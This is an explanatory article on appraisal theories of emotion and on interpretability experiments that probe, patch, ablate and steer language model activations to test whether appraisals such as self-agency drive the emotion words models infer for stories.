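# Testing whether appraisals cause emotional responses inside language models

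## Appraisals, emotions and what happens inside a language model

Appraisal theory is a family of theories in psychology about what causes particular emotions. According to these theories, what a person feels depends on how they evaluate, or appraise, an event. For example, the same break-up will probably make someone feel sad if they blame circumstances, such as a job in another city, but guilty if they think they caused it.

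A language model, a program trained to predict text, can usually supply a sensible emotion word for a story like this. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) studied how it does so, using the contrast between guilt and sadness to explain their idea. The model might compute something like "this person caused it" before producing the word "guilt", or it might get from the story to the emotion word in some other way. Researchers can look for such an evaluation among the numbers a model computes, change it, and check whether the emotion word changes as appraisal theory predicts. Guilt and sadness are a useful pair because both are unpleasant, so a model that represented only whether an event was good or bad could not tell them apart.

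### Appraisal theory and its dimensions

Appraisal theories share the premise that an emotional reaction is "based on the individual's subjective appraisal or evaluation" of what came before it (Scherer, 1997). In *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions* (1993), Richard Lazarus, a founder of the field, called the approach "cognitive mediational" because the appraisal comes between the event and the emotion. In *Progress on a cognitive-motivational-relational theory of emotion*, he also argued that each pattern of appraisals adds up to a "core relational theme", roughly the event's meaning for the person.

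Real break-ups support the premise. Roseman, Spindel and Jose (1990), in *Appraisals of Emotion-Eliciting Events*, asked 161 people to write about times they had felt particular emotions. One woman, asked about sadness, described a break-up that she and her boyfriend had talked through and agreed was for the best. Another, asked about anger, described a break-up in which her boyfriend left because he wanted to see other girls, and she felt he had "absolutely no right" to treat her that way. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) points out that a break-up can also bring relief if it ends a bad relationship.

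To make predictions, a theory has to say which evaluations matter. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth proposed eight appraisal dimensions in 1985, asked people to recall experiences of 15 emotions, and found that the ratings fell along six. Ellsworth and Smith (1988), in *From Appraisal to Emotion*, list them:

- pleasantness
- anticipated effort
- attentional activity, or how much the person wants to attend to the event
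- certainty about what is happening
- human agency, which runs from "I am responsible" to "someone else is"
- situational control, which runs from control by people to control by impersonal circumstances

Pleasantness explained the largest share of the differences among the 15 emotions, but it did little to distinguish the negative emotions from each other. Those differed mainly in agency: shame and guilt went with self-agency, anger with other-agency, and sadness with circumstances beyond anyone's control.

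Other theorists propose different sets of appraisals. Ira Roseman's 1984 theory has five: whether the event fits the person's motives, whether those motives concern a reward or a punishment, how certain the outcome is, who or what caused it, and whether the person feels weak or strong. Scherer's 1988 theory has a series of checks for novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, significance for goals, ability to cope and fit with moral standards, most of them with several parts. The two theories overlap considerably but sometimes lead to different predictions. Scherer predicted that guilt would follow events that help a person's goals, as when a student cheats successfully in an exam, whereas Roseman predicted that it would follow events that go against the person's motives. The recollections that Roseman and colleagues collected supported his prediction about guilt, though his predictions about weakness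 and strength failed. The dispute over guilt matters to anyone looking for "pleasantness" inside a model, because the word can cover several evaluations that sometimes differ for the same event.

Most of this evidence comes from studies that start with an emotion and then measure appraisals. Ellsworth and Smith reversed this order, which makes their study more similar to the experiments on language models. They asked 240 students to recall an unpleasant experience that they had appraised in a given way, and then to rate what they had felt on scales from 1 to 9. As the theory predicts for agency, students who recalled being responsible or in control themselves reported more guilt (5.00 against 2.97) and less anger (4.51 against 5.80) than those who recalled someone else being responsible or in control.

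The evidence for sadness was weaker. Students reported more sadness for events governed by circumstances than for events that people controlled (6.91 against 5.50), but they also rated the former as more unpleasant, more important and more full of obstacles. Once Ellsworth and Smith controlled for the other appraisals, the difference in sadness was no longer significant. Appraisals tend to occur together, and researchers face the same problem when they try to change just one inside a model. The prediction that uncertainty brings fear had even less support, since students who recalled uncertain situations did not show the expected difference in emotion.

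### How strong the links are

*Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) pooled 2,634 effect sizes from 309 studies to test how well such predictions hold in general. Of the links between appraisals and emotions that earlier theorists had predicted, 75.0% were statistically significant, with a mean correlation of .33. The table shows Roseman's 1984 profiles for six emotions beside some of the correlations. Yeo and Ong call agency "accountability", and "n.s." marks a correlation that does not differ significantly from zero.

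| Emotion | Profile in Roseman's theory | Pleasantness | Self-agency | Other-agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Unwelcome event, another person caused it | −.42 | .05 (n.s.) | .37 |
| Guilt | Unwelcome event, the person caused it | −.17 (n.s.) | .41 | −.01 (n.s.) |
| Pride | Welcome event, the person caused it | .20 | .39 | −.05 (n.s.) |
| Joy | Welcome and certain event, circumstances caused it | .64 | .20 | .01 (n.s.) |
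| Sadness | Unwelcome and certain event, circumstances caused it | −.45 | .14 | .11 |
| Fear | Unwelcome and uncertain event, circumstances caused it | −.40 | .22 | .07 (n.s.) |

Guilt and pride have nearly the same correlation with self-agency, so a stronger sense of "I did this" does not by itself favour guilt over pride. The prediction also depends on whether the event was welcome. Self-agency correlates more strongly with guilt (.41) than with sadness (.14), as the break-up example suggests it should. Among these six emotions, other-agency is fairly specific to anger.

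The theory looks weaker on certainty. In Roseman's theory, sadness follows from outcomes that are certain, but Yeo and Ong find that sadness goes with *less* certainty (−.29, from only five effect sizes). Part of the conflict is probably due to different meanings of "certainty". Roseman means certainty that the outcome will occur, while the questionnaire item in the meta-analysis is about knowing what is going on. For example, a person can be sure that a relationship is over without knowing why.

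None of these correlations is close to 1. Even the link between self-agency and guilt accounts for only about 17% of the variation in guilt, and its strength varies widely from study to study. Yeo and Ong also highlight many links that nobody had predicted, with a mean correlation of .27, compared with .33 for the predicted links. For example, threat correlates with guilt at .24. Showing that a change in an appraisal shifts *some* emotion is therefore weak support for the theory. A convincing test must show that the predicted emotions rise while others stay the same or fall. Most of the pooled findings are also correlational, and psychologists still dispute whether appraisals cause emotions in people.

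### The parts of a transformer

The models in these experiments are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each computing a new list for every token. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Tak and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model with 16 layers.

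Each layer has two working parts. The attention units bring in information from earlier tokens, so that the word "her" late in a story can pick up something about the woman in its first line. The feed-forward units then process what has collected at a single token, without access to the others. Both parts add their results to a running sum that the next layer reads. This sum is the residual stream, or hidden state. For token $t$ at layer $l$:

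$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the feed-forward units add. Because the layers work by addition, a researcher can add a vector too. A vector added at layer 9 becomes part of the input to layer 10, which contains no separate record of where the vector came from.

A language model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last token of the input. After the final layer, it converts that residual stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next. When a prompt tells a story and stops where an emotion word should follow, whatever the model has computed about the story can affect that word only if it reaches the last token. Tak and colleagues therefore concentrate on this position, and they compare only the scores of the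 emotion words on their list.

### Reading activations and changing them

A *direction* is a vector in activation space along which a concept such as pleasantness appears to vary. Activations for pleasant events lie further along it than activations for unpleasant ones. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode concepts this way, and Tak and colleagues acknowledge that their work depends on it.

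A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to predict a label or rating, such as how much someone else caused the event, from a language model's activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information, but the language model may not use it.

The other methods change the model's computation. *Activation patching* replaces an activation from one input with the matching activation from another. For example, a researcher might copy an activation from a guilt story into the model's run on a sadness story. If the output changes from "sadness" to "guilt", the copied activation carried information that helps decide the answer.

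*Ablation* removes an activation, a component or a direction, and the researcher observes how the output changes. If nothing changes, either the model did not need that part for the task or another part can replace it.

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. If the computation works as appraisal theory suggests, adding a self-agency direction during a sad story should push the model's answer towards guilt, and subtracting it during a guilt story should push the answer away from guilt.

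Patching is too coarse to test a single appraisal. The activation from the guilt story may already contain the emotion itself, along with every appraisal that goes with it, so a successful transfer does not show which of these changed the model's answer. Patching is better suited to finding the layers where the model forms its answer. Testing one appraisal requires a more selective change, such as steering along a single direction.

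### Inferring, expressing and feeling

"Emotion in a language model" can mean three things. Emotion inference is naming the emotion that a person in a described situation would feel. Emotion expression is producing text that sounds angry, joyful and so on. Felt emotion would be an experience the model has.

A model can do one of these without the others. It can write "she probably felt furious" in a level tone, which is inference without expression, and it can write a furious letter for a character without inferring anyone's feelings from a story. Tak and colleagues measure inference, other experiments look at expression, and none of these methods measures feeling. When steering switches a model's answer from "sadness" to "guilt", the answer is still about someone in a story, and the appraisal that changed is the one the model attributes to that person.

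Psychologists also distinguish between inferring an emotion and feeling it. In an early test of his theory, Roseman gave people short stories and asked how strongly the characters would feel various emotions. He and his colleagues later criticised this design because the participants had inferred the emotions and might have felt something else if the events had happened to them. This is a serious weakness in a study of people's feelings, but it makes the design more suitable for comparison with a language model, which is also reading about somebody else. The correlations in the table come largely from people reporting their own emotions, so they are only a rough guide to how a good reader, human or machine, should judge a character's emotions.

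### Why asking the model is not enough

The simplest way to find out whether a model uses appraisals would be to ask it, and Yeo and Jaidka (2025) did something close to this in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*. They wrote 432 short vignettes based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate with or betray the other. The vignettes varied the outcome, whether the character thought it was fair, and whom the character held accountable. Four models then picked the character's most likely emotion from a list of six. The models chose the emotion that appraisal theory predicts between 52.0% and 57.9% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

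The models' ratings of how strong each emotion would be depended mainly on the outcome and on fairness, and hardly at all on accountability. When Yeo and Jaidka reversed the task, giving the emotion and asking for the appraisals, Llama 3.1 8B gave accountability ratings that did not differ reliably between emotions. The other three models showed differences but had trouble matching accountability to the right emotions. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025 and three are small, so current models may well do better.

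Models can also rate appraisals directly. In *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models*, the best prompted model, Qwen2.5-72B, rated everyday events only modestly better than chance. Its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.85 points, compared with 1.10 for random ratings.

Much better scores on either test would still leave the main question open. Appraisal theory is in textbooks, and ordinary writing often connects blame with guilt. A model trained on such text could explain perfectly how responsibility leads to guilt without using responsibility to produce its own answers to emotion questions. Suppose it reads a story about a break-up, outputs "guilt", and then, when asked, rates the character's responsibility as high. It may have computed responsibility first and derived guilt from it. But it might equally have computed each separately from the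 story, or computed guilt first and inferred the responsibility that usually goes with it. Its answers would be the same in all three cases. Poor scores are ambiguous too. Llama's flat ratings show that it did not report accountability reliably, but it may still have used accountability somewhere in the computation.

Rewriting the story does not separate the effect of an appraisal from the effect of the words that express it. If a researcher adds the sentence "she knew it was her fault" and the model's answer changes to guilt, the appraisal may have caused the change, but so may a direct association between the words "fault" and "guilt". Steering lets the researcher change only the model's activations and keep every word of the story the same.

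## Choosing a task and finding the layers where the emotion is decided

Before changing an appraisal inside a model, a researcher needs a task where the model's emotion answer is easy to measure, and a layer where a change can still affect that answer. Tak and colleagues looked for both in ten open models, two each from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. The models have between 1 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

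### The events and the forced choice

The events come from crowd-enVENT, a dataset of short descriptions that people wrote about their own lives. Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2023) collected them for *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* by asking 2,379 people to complete a sentence such as "I felt anger when…", for one of 12 emotions or for no particular emotion. Participants then rated the event from 1 to 5 for each appraisal. For self-agency, for example, they rated how far their own behaviour had caused the event. Many early descriptions were about births, exams and deaths, so later participants received a list of topics to avoid.

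The correct figures for this dataset, from Troiano and colleagues, are 6,600 events and 21 appraisals. Each label has 550 events, except guilt and shame, which have 275 each. Tak and colleagues give inconsistent figures. Their main text reports 6,800 events and 23 appraisals, while their appendix lists 21 appraisals and event counts that add up to 6,000.

The labels and ratings record what the writer felt and thought, which a reader can only guess. Troiano and colleagues showed 1,200 of the descriptions to five readers each, with the emotion words blanked out. The readers' appraisal ratings differed from the writers' by a root mean square error of 1.57 points on the five-point scale. A language model has the same text as those readers, so it is unlikely to recover the writers' ratings precisely.

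Tak and colleagues prompted each model with the question "What are the inferred emotions in the following contexts?" and two solved examples, the birth of a first child (joy) and the death of a dog (sadness). The new event follows, and the prompt ends with "Answer:", so the next token should be an emotion word. When any word was allowed, Llama 3.2 1B rarely produced the emotion word used by the writer of the event description. The researchers therefore compared only the scores of the 13 emotion labels and took the highest-scoring label as the model's answer.

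This restriction makes the answers easy to count, but the model may have given a higher score to a word outside the list. It also means that "guilt" can become the top answer because the score for "sadness" fell, even if the score for "guilt" didn't rise.

With the restriction, every model matched the writer's label at least about 40% of the time. Chance is about 7%, and human readers match the label about 50% of the time.

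### Keeping only the correct answers

For the rest of the analysis, Tak and colleagues kept only the events that each model had labelled correctly, at least 2,700 per model. This makes sense because a model that mislabels an event may have no successful inference in its activations to find. The filter also gives patching a clear starting point, because the model produces a known answer for each story in a pair.

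The drawback is that the remaining events are probably the more typical ones. All five of Troiano's readers chose fear for "A housemate came at me with a knife", as the writer had. All five also chose sadness for a writer who had put together a funeral service for an aunt, but that writer had felt pride. If a model also answers "sadness", the filter removes that event.

The filter tends to remove the events that would be most useful for testing appraisal theory, where a model that uses appraisals and a model that uses word associations could give different answers. For example, someone who organises a funeral is responsible for something they may be proud of, while the word "funeral" suggests sadness. In the knife example, both models would probably answer "fear".

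It also leaves some emotions with few examples, as Tak and colleagues acknowledge. If a model labelled 40% of guilt stories correctly, which is the average accuracy, only about 110 would remain.

In the filtered data, the label for the writer's emotion always matches the model's answer. So a probe that predicts this label from the activations could be detecting the writer's emotion, or just the word the model is about to output.

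### Probing each layer

Tak and colleagues began by training a separate linear probe at each layer, using the activation at the last token:

$$\hat{y} = W^\top x + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns, and $\hat{y}$ contains a score for each emotion. The researchers trained some probes on the residual stream and others on what the attention and feed-forward units add to it.

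In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on new events rose until about layer 10 of 16 and then levelled off. The other nine models showed a similar pattern, with most of the improvement complete by the middle layers.

Linear probes have low accuracy in the early layers, but they can miss information that is present there. When the researchers used a slightly more complex probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, accuracy in the early layers improved considerably, though it still peaked around layer 10. The change in accuracy with depth therefore partly reflects how easily a linear probe can read the emotion.

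Probe accuracy also needs to be compared with how well the words alone predict the emotion. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which covers ten emotion categories, the best probe reached 63.6% accuracy on new texts, while a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 54.6%. Most of what the probe could predict was therefore available from word choice, without any appraisal of the event.

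### Moving the answer from one story to another

Probes cannot show that the model uses the information, so Tak and colleagues turned to activation patching. They copied last-token activations from one story (the source) into the model's run on another with a different label (the target):

$$x_t^{(l)} \leftarrow \hat{x}_t^{(l)}$$

They counted a success only if the model's answer changed to the source story's emotion. A change from "sadness" to "shame" did not count if the source label was "guilt".

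Patching the residual stream of Llama 3.2 1B had no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 10 onwards it transferred the emotion with a high success rate. Success in the last few layers is expected, since the model computes its answer directly from the final residual stream at this token. The high success rate at layer 10, six layers before the end, is more informative.

Patching the attention outputs alone worked mainly in layers 9 to 11, and patching the feed-forward outputs alone worked mainly in the same layers or slightly later. Tak and colleagues suggest that attention in these layers gathers emotional information from the story and brings it to the last token, where the feed-forward units process it further.

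These layer numbers are approximate because the researchers patched five neighbouring layers at once when comparing all ten models. In a 16-layer model, a window centred on layer 10 covers layers 8 to 12, almost a third of the network. They repeated the attention experiment on Llama 3.2 1B with windows of one, three and five layers, using 200 pairs of stories. Success increased clearly with window size, but the peak stayed at layer 10. The emotion answer therefore seems to depend on several neighbouring layers together, with layer 10 near the centre. Larger models needed wider windows.

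Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, did not find the same result for attention, although their prompt, much like Tak's, contained an instruction and solved examples. Patching attention or feed-forward outputs had little success even across five layers, and only patching the residual stream worked well. They concluded that emotion information is spread across layers. Both studies indicate that the later residual stream carries the answer, but the claim that a few attention layers deliver it is less secure.

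*Whether, Not Which* (2026) raises a different doubt. It describes patching between texts with and without emotion keywords, and concludes that patching transfers the presence of strong emotion more than the particular emotion. However, one of its main comparisons has only eight pairs of texts. Tak's results are also less likely to have this explanation, because their stricter criterion requires the source story's exact label, which a general signal of strong emotion would not reliably produce.

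### Removing parts of the computation

Tak and colleagues also tried ablation at the last token, in two versions. In one, they set an activation to zero. In the other, they replaced it with a random vector $r$ of the same length:

$$x \leftarrow \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert}\, r$$

The random version tests whether the effect comes simply from making the activation smaller. The filter had kept only correct answers, so accuracy started at 100% and any fall was due to the intervention.

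Removing the attention output from one layer of Llama 3.2 1B at a time caused a clear drop in accuracy at layer 10. Removing layer 10's feed-forward output lowered accuracy much less. With wider windows of layers, the greatest effect came from layers 9 to 11.

After layer 10, they could remove a whole layer's attention output, at every token in the prompt, and accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the last token has already received most of what it needs from the story. (It is weaker evidence that those later layers do nothing, since other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one.)

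### Where attention goes, and a control task

To see what information the attention units brought to the last token, the researchers recorded the three tokens that each unit weighted most heavily from that position, across the whole dataset. In the early layers, these were mostly tokens that mark the structure of the prompt. Layer 9 was the first in which emotionally important words from the story were among the most heavily weighted. In the last few layers, attention fell mainly on the last token itself.

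This fits the ablation results well, but we can't tell from heavy attention to a word like "died" what the unit copied from it, because by layer 9 the activation at that word also contains information from earlier words.

Tak and colleagues ran a control to test whether layers 9 to 11 are simply where this model collects any answer from a story. They kept the format of the prompt but asked for the first word of each description, so the correct answer for "My dog died last week" was "My". Patching worked best in the final layers for this task, and there was less sign of a distinct region, so the format of the prompt does not explain the result for emotions. Changing the wording of the emotion prompt or the number of examples also made little difference.

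This control is easy, though, because naming the first word doesn't require understanding the story. Asking whether the event happened at work, for example, would test whether layers 9 to 11 have a special role in emotion or a general role in comprehension.

### A different view from sparse autoencoders

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *From Syntax to Emotion*, disagree with Tak's account of where emotions form. They argue that the middle layers mostly contain concepts associated with emotions, and that features for the emotions themselves appear later.

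Their method uses sparse autoencoders. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, but the model has to represent far more concepts than that. The concepts overlap, so a single number in the activation usually has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites the activation $h$ as a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

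$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative values into zeros. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first part penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature, and each feature has its own direction in activation space. The autoencoders for Gemma have about 16,000 features per layer. Ideally each one stands for a single concept, such as punctuation or fear. Their developers used language models to write a short description of each feature, based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

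Shu and colleagues applied existing autoencoders to Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 9,870 texts from four datasets, including crowd-enVENT, and studied anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust. For each emotion, they selected the most active features at the last token, grouped their descriptions into 82 topics, and had GPT-4o-mini sort the topics into syntax, concepts and emotions. Syntax features appeared in the earliest layers, followed by concept features and then emotion features.

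They then traced causes backwards. They set each late feature to zero, measured how much the emotion word's score changed, and kept the 5% with the largest effects. Next they removed middle-phase features to see which ones changed the late features they had kept, and repeated the procedure for the early phase. In Gemma 2 2B this produced 105 influential features, only 28 of them from the first two phases. Most of those 28 concerned syntax and affected several emotions alike.

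One of their examples is a passenger whose plane hits heavy turbulence and suddenly drops. In Gemma 2 2B, a layer 16 feature for stunts and action scenes strengthens a layer 17 feature for evacuations and emergencies, which strengthens a layer 18 fear feature. More fear features appear in later layers, up to the last.

The method also works less well for some emotions. The descriptions of the influential features for disgust referred to things like power dynamics and personal identity crises, and none mentioned disgust. Either the model builds disgust from related concepts or the autoencoder does not isolate it well.

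### How much do the two accounts disagree?

The two results are closer in relative depth than "middle" and "late" suggest. The earliest third-phase features that Shu and colleagues list for Gemma 2 2B are at layers 16 and 17 of 26, or 62% to 65% of the way through. Tak's probes stop improving after layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B, which is 63% of the way through. In Gemma, however, emotion features keep appearing in later layers.

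The task accounts for some of the remaining difference. Tak's prompt has a question and solved examples, while Shu's is a single unfinished sentence. Maheswaran and Desarkar show that the choice of prompt matters. They trained probes for six emotions on Llama 3.2 1B, with and without an instruction to identify the emotion. The table gives some of the probes' accuracies on crowd-enVENT and on a set of Twitter posts, with layers counted from 0.

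| Layer | Events, no instruction | Events, instruction | Tweets, no instruction | Tweets, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .39 | .35 | .48 | .46 |
| 3 | .64 | .58 | .55 | .58 |
| 6 | .71 | .64 | .55 | .59 |
| 9 | .68 | .77 | .54 | .69 |
| 12 | .64 | .77 | .53 | .79 |
| 15 | .69 | .79 | .55 | .80 |

Without an instruction, accuracy on the events reaches its maximum by layer 6. With one, it climbs to a higher level around layer 9, close to Tak's result. For tweets, the instruction makes a much larger difference and accuracy keeps rising for several more layers. Even within this one small model, the "emotion layer" varies with the type of text and whether there is an instruction.

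The choice of emotions also matters. Shu and colleagues trained probes on the features of Gemma 2 2B. The probes could separate positive from negative emotions by layer 5, but they reliably distinguished fear and sadness from anger only after layer 13, and disgust from anger only after layer 17. They still confused surprise with joy at the last layer. Averaging over all emotions hides these differences. The study's six emotions also leave out guilt and pride, the two for which self-agency matters most.

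The relevant layers also differ between models. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that emotion probes work best halfway through Llama 3.2 3B, but three quarters of the way through Qwen3 4B. In Shu's results, the late appearance of emotion features is clearest in the two Gemma models.

The method probably explains the most, because the two groups measure different things. A linear probe succeeds if anything in the activation separates the emotions, including a feature for evacuations. An autoencoder feature counts as an emotion only if its description is explicitly about emotion. That boundary is rather blurry, since a feature for "emotional conflict and interpersonal relationships" was counted as a concept. Some of the late emotion features may also reflect the word the model is about to produce, because they are close to the output and strongly affect that word's score.

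Patching can't tell us whether a layer represents the emotion itself or only the situation that leads to it. If the residual stream at layer 10 contains "emergency on a plane" and later layers turn this into "fear", copying that residual stream into another story will still transfer the answer. Tak's experiments show that the last token has enough information to determine the emotion by about layer 10, but that information may not yet be in the form of an emotion.

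### What this leaves open about appraisals

The same uncertainty applies to appraisals, since a patched activation can carry both the emotion and its appraisals. It could also carry just a trace of words like "cheated" that often appear near "guilt".

The turbulence example offers little evidence of appraisals. The features between the event and fear describe kinds of situation, such as stunts and evacuations. None describes how the passenger evaluates the drop, for instance as unexpected or out of their control. But Shu and colleagues were not looking for appraisals, and their topic categories did not include them. An appraisal could also be spread across many features with unrelated descriptions.

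Results on the dataset itself also suggest that a model would need more than appraisals to do this task well. Troiano and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the writer's emotion and scored them with F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, averaged over the 13 labels. A classifier that received only the writer's 21 appraisal ratings scored .35, compared with .08 for random guessing. One that received only the text scored .59. Adding the appraisal ratings to the text raised the score only to .61.

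Guilt was the exception, improving from .48 to .58. So appraisals may add little to the text for most emotions but still matter for guilt, where the text alone often leaves the writer's responsibility unclear. Human readers can also recognise an emotion without matching the writer's appraisals. All five recognised disgust in a remark about someone's massive toenails, although their appraisal ratings were far from the writer's.

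The order of the layers does not show whether appraisals cause emotions either. Tak and colleagues found that probes for appraisals also stop improving around layer 10, so appraisals do not clearly appear before emotions. Testing whether an appraisal leads to an emotion requires changing the appraisal on its own. The localisation results suggest trying this at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, where information from the story is starting to reach the last token and the answer can still change.

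## Extracting an appraisal direction and separating it from the others

To steer an appraisal at layer 9, a researcher first needs a direction for it. Tak and colleagues got theirs by fitting regressions to people's ratings of real events. The main alternative is to write pairs of texts that differ in one appraisal and compare the activations they produce. With either method, the directions for different appraisals tend to overlap, so researchers then subtract from each direction the part it shares with the others.

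### Regression on human ratings

Tak and colleagues recorded the model's activation $x$ at the last token for each event in crowd-enVENT, and fitted a linear regression that estimates the writer's rating of an appraisal from the activation:

$$\hat{r}_a = v_a^\top x + b_a$$

Here $\hat{r}_a$ is the estimated rating for appraisal $a$, and $b_a$ is a constant. The vector $v_a$ contains one weight for each number in the activation $x$. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives $v_a^\top x$, which I'll call the *readout* of the appraisal. Tak and colleagues fitted a separate regression for every appraisal at every layer and used $v_a$ as the appraisal's direction.

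This method uses descriptions of people's own experiences and the whole rating scale. One set of events provides the directions for all the appraisals. Its weakness is that the regression uses anything in the activation that helps predict the rating. If many of the pleasant events are birthdays, "birthday" can become part of the direction for pleasantness.

### The mean difference between matched texts

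The second method starts with $N$ pairs of texts. One text in each pair has a high level of the appraisal and the other has a low level. The direction is the average difference between their activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\right)$$

*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) used this formula for two appraisals that contribute to jealousy. In one of the paper's pairs, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show. The next performer sounds like a professional in one version and forgets the words in the other. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels out what they have in common, such as the talent show and the narrator's failure.

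The main advantage is that the researcher controls what differs between the texts. The method also requires no fitting beyond computing averages. However, any two groups of activations have a mean difference, even groups chosen at random. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) therefore projects activations onto the line through the two means to measure how well the groups separate. This test is most informative on texts that were not used to compute the means.

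Matched texts can also differ in more than the intended appraisal. In the talent show pair, the audience is "amazed" in one version and things become "awkward" in the other, so the two versions probably also differ somewhat in general pleasantness.

### The best direction for reading may not be the best for steering

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the event's pleasantness plus noise from the length of the text, and the second is only that noise. The best way to read pleasantness is to subtract the second number from the first, using the weights (1, −1). But a more pleasant event changes only the first number, so the direction of change is (1, 0). Pushing the activation along (1, −1) would also change the number for text length.

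Regression weights are designed for reading, while a mean difference estimates the direction of change. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this matters in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They constructed a series of directions between the two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

$\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The direction corrects strongly for variation within groups when $\lambda$ is small, as a good classifier does, and becomes the mean difference when $\lambda$ is very large. To compare these directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker steered along each one until this changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

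The best direction for reading was never the best for steering in the main tests. With the best reading directions, a text that had the concept scored higher than one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. The best reading direction steered sentiment about as well as the mean difference did, but for truthfulness it had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

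Sentiment is closer to pleasantness than truthfulness is, so directions from the regression method may steer only slightly worse for that appraisal. However, Sadeghi and Becker did not test any appraisals, and their directions come from a formula rather than a trained regression. A simple check would be to compute both kinds of direction from the same events and compare how well they steer.

### Why the appraisals need to be separated

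Events that people find pleasant usually also help their goals and often leave them with more control. The table shows some of the writers' average ratings in crowd-enVENT, a dataset from Troiano and colleagues.

| Emotion | Pleasantness | Goal support | Own control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Pride | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Relief | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Guilt | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Fear | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
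| Anger | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Sadness | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Across the averages for all 13 labels, pleasantness and goal support have a correlation of about .99. For pleasantness and control it is about .55, with guilt as the clearest exception. (Correlations across individual events are probably weaker, because averaging hides the differences between events with the same label.)

A regression for pleasantness could therefore do well by relying on goal support instead. If steering along its direction produced more joy, we wouldn't know which appraisal was responsible. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) steers models along valence, arousal and dominance (roughly pleasantness, excitement and control) and acknowledges the same problem, that overlap between the three makes their effects hard to isolate.

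Pleasantness and goal support can still vary separately. In *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (2026), annotators' labels of "annoyed" and "desperate" both went with low pleasantness, but only "desperate" went with low goal support. Events with these labels, or matched texts that vary one appraisal at a time, would help to distinguish the two before any calculation.

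### Subtracting the shared part

Tak and colleagues, like Shou and Guan, separate the directions by orthogonalisation. Let $v_1$ be the direction to isolate, and let the columns of the matrix $V$ be the directions for the other appraisals. Any combination of those others can be written as $Vc$, where $c$ is a list of coefficients. The combination closest to $v_1$ is the one that leaves a remainder perpendicular to every column of $V$:

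$$V^\top(v_1 - Vc) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = (V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top v_1$$

The shared part is then $Vc = Pv_1$, where $P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$. Subtracting it leaves

$$z_1 = v_1 - Pv_1 = (I - P)v_1$$

Because $V^\top z_1 = 0$, adding any multiple of $z_1$ to an activation leaves the readouts of all the other appraisals unchanged.

As a two-dimensional example, let $v_1 = (1, 0)$ stand for pleasantness and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ for goal support. Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) Moving 5 units along $v_1$ raises the pleasantness readout by 5, but also raises the goal support readout by 3.

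The part of $v_1$ that lies along $v_2$ is $0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48)$. Subtracting it gives

$$z_1 = (1, 0) - (0.36, 0.48) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

This vector has length 0.8, so dividing it by 0.8 gives the unit vector (0.8, −0.6). Moving the activation 5 units in this direction adds (4, −3) to it. The pleasantness readout rises by 4, and the goal support readout changes by $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times (-3) = 0$.

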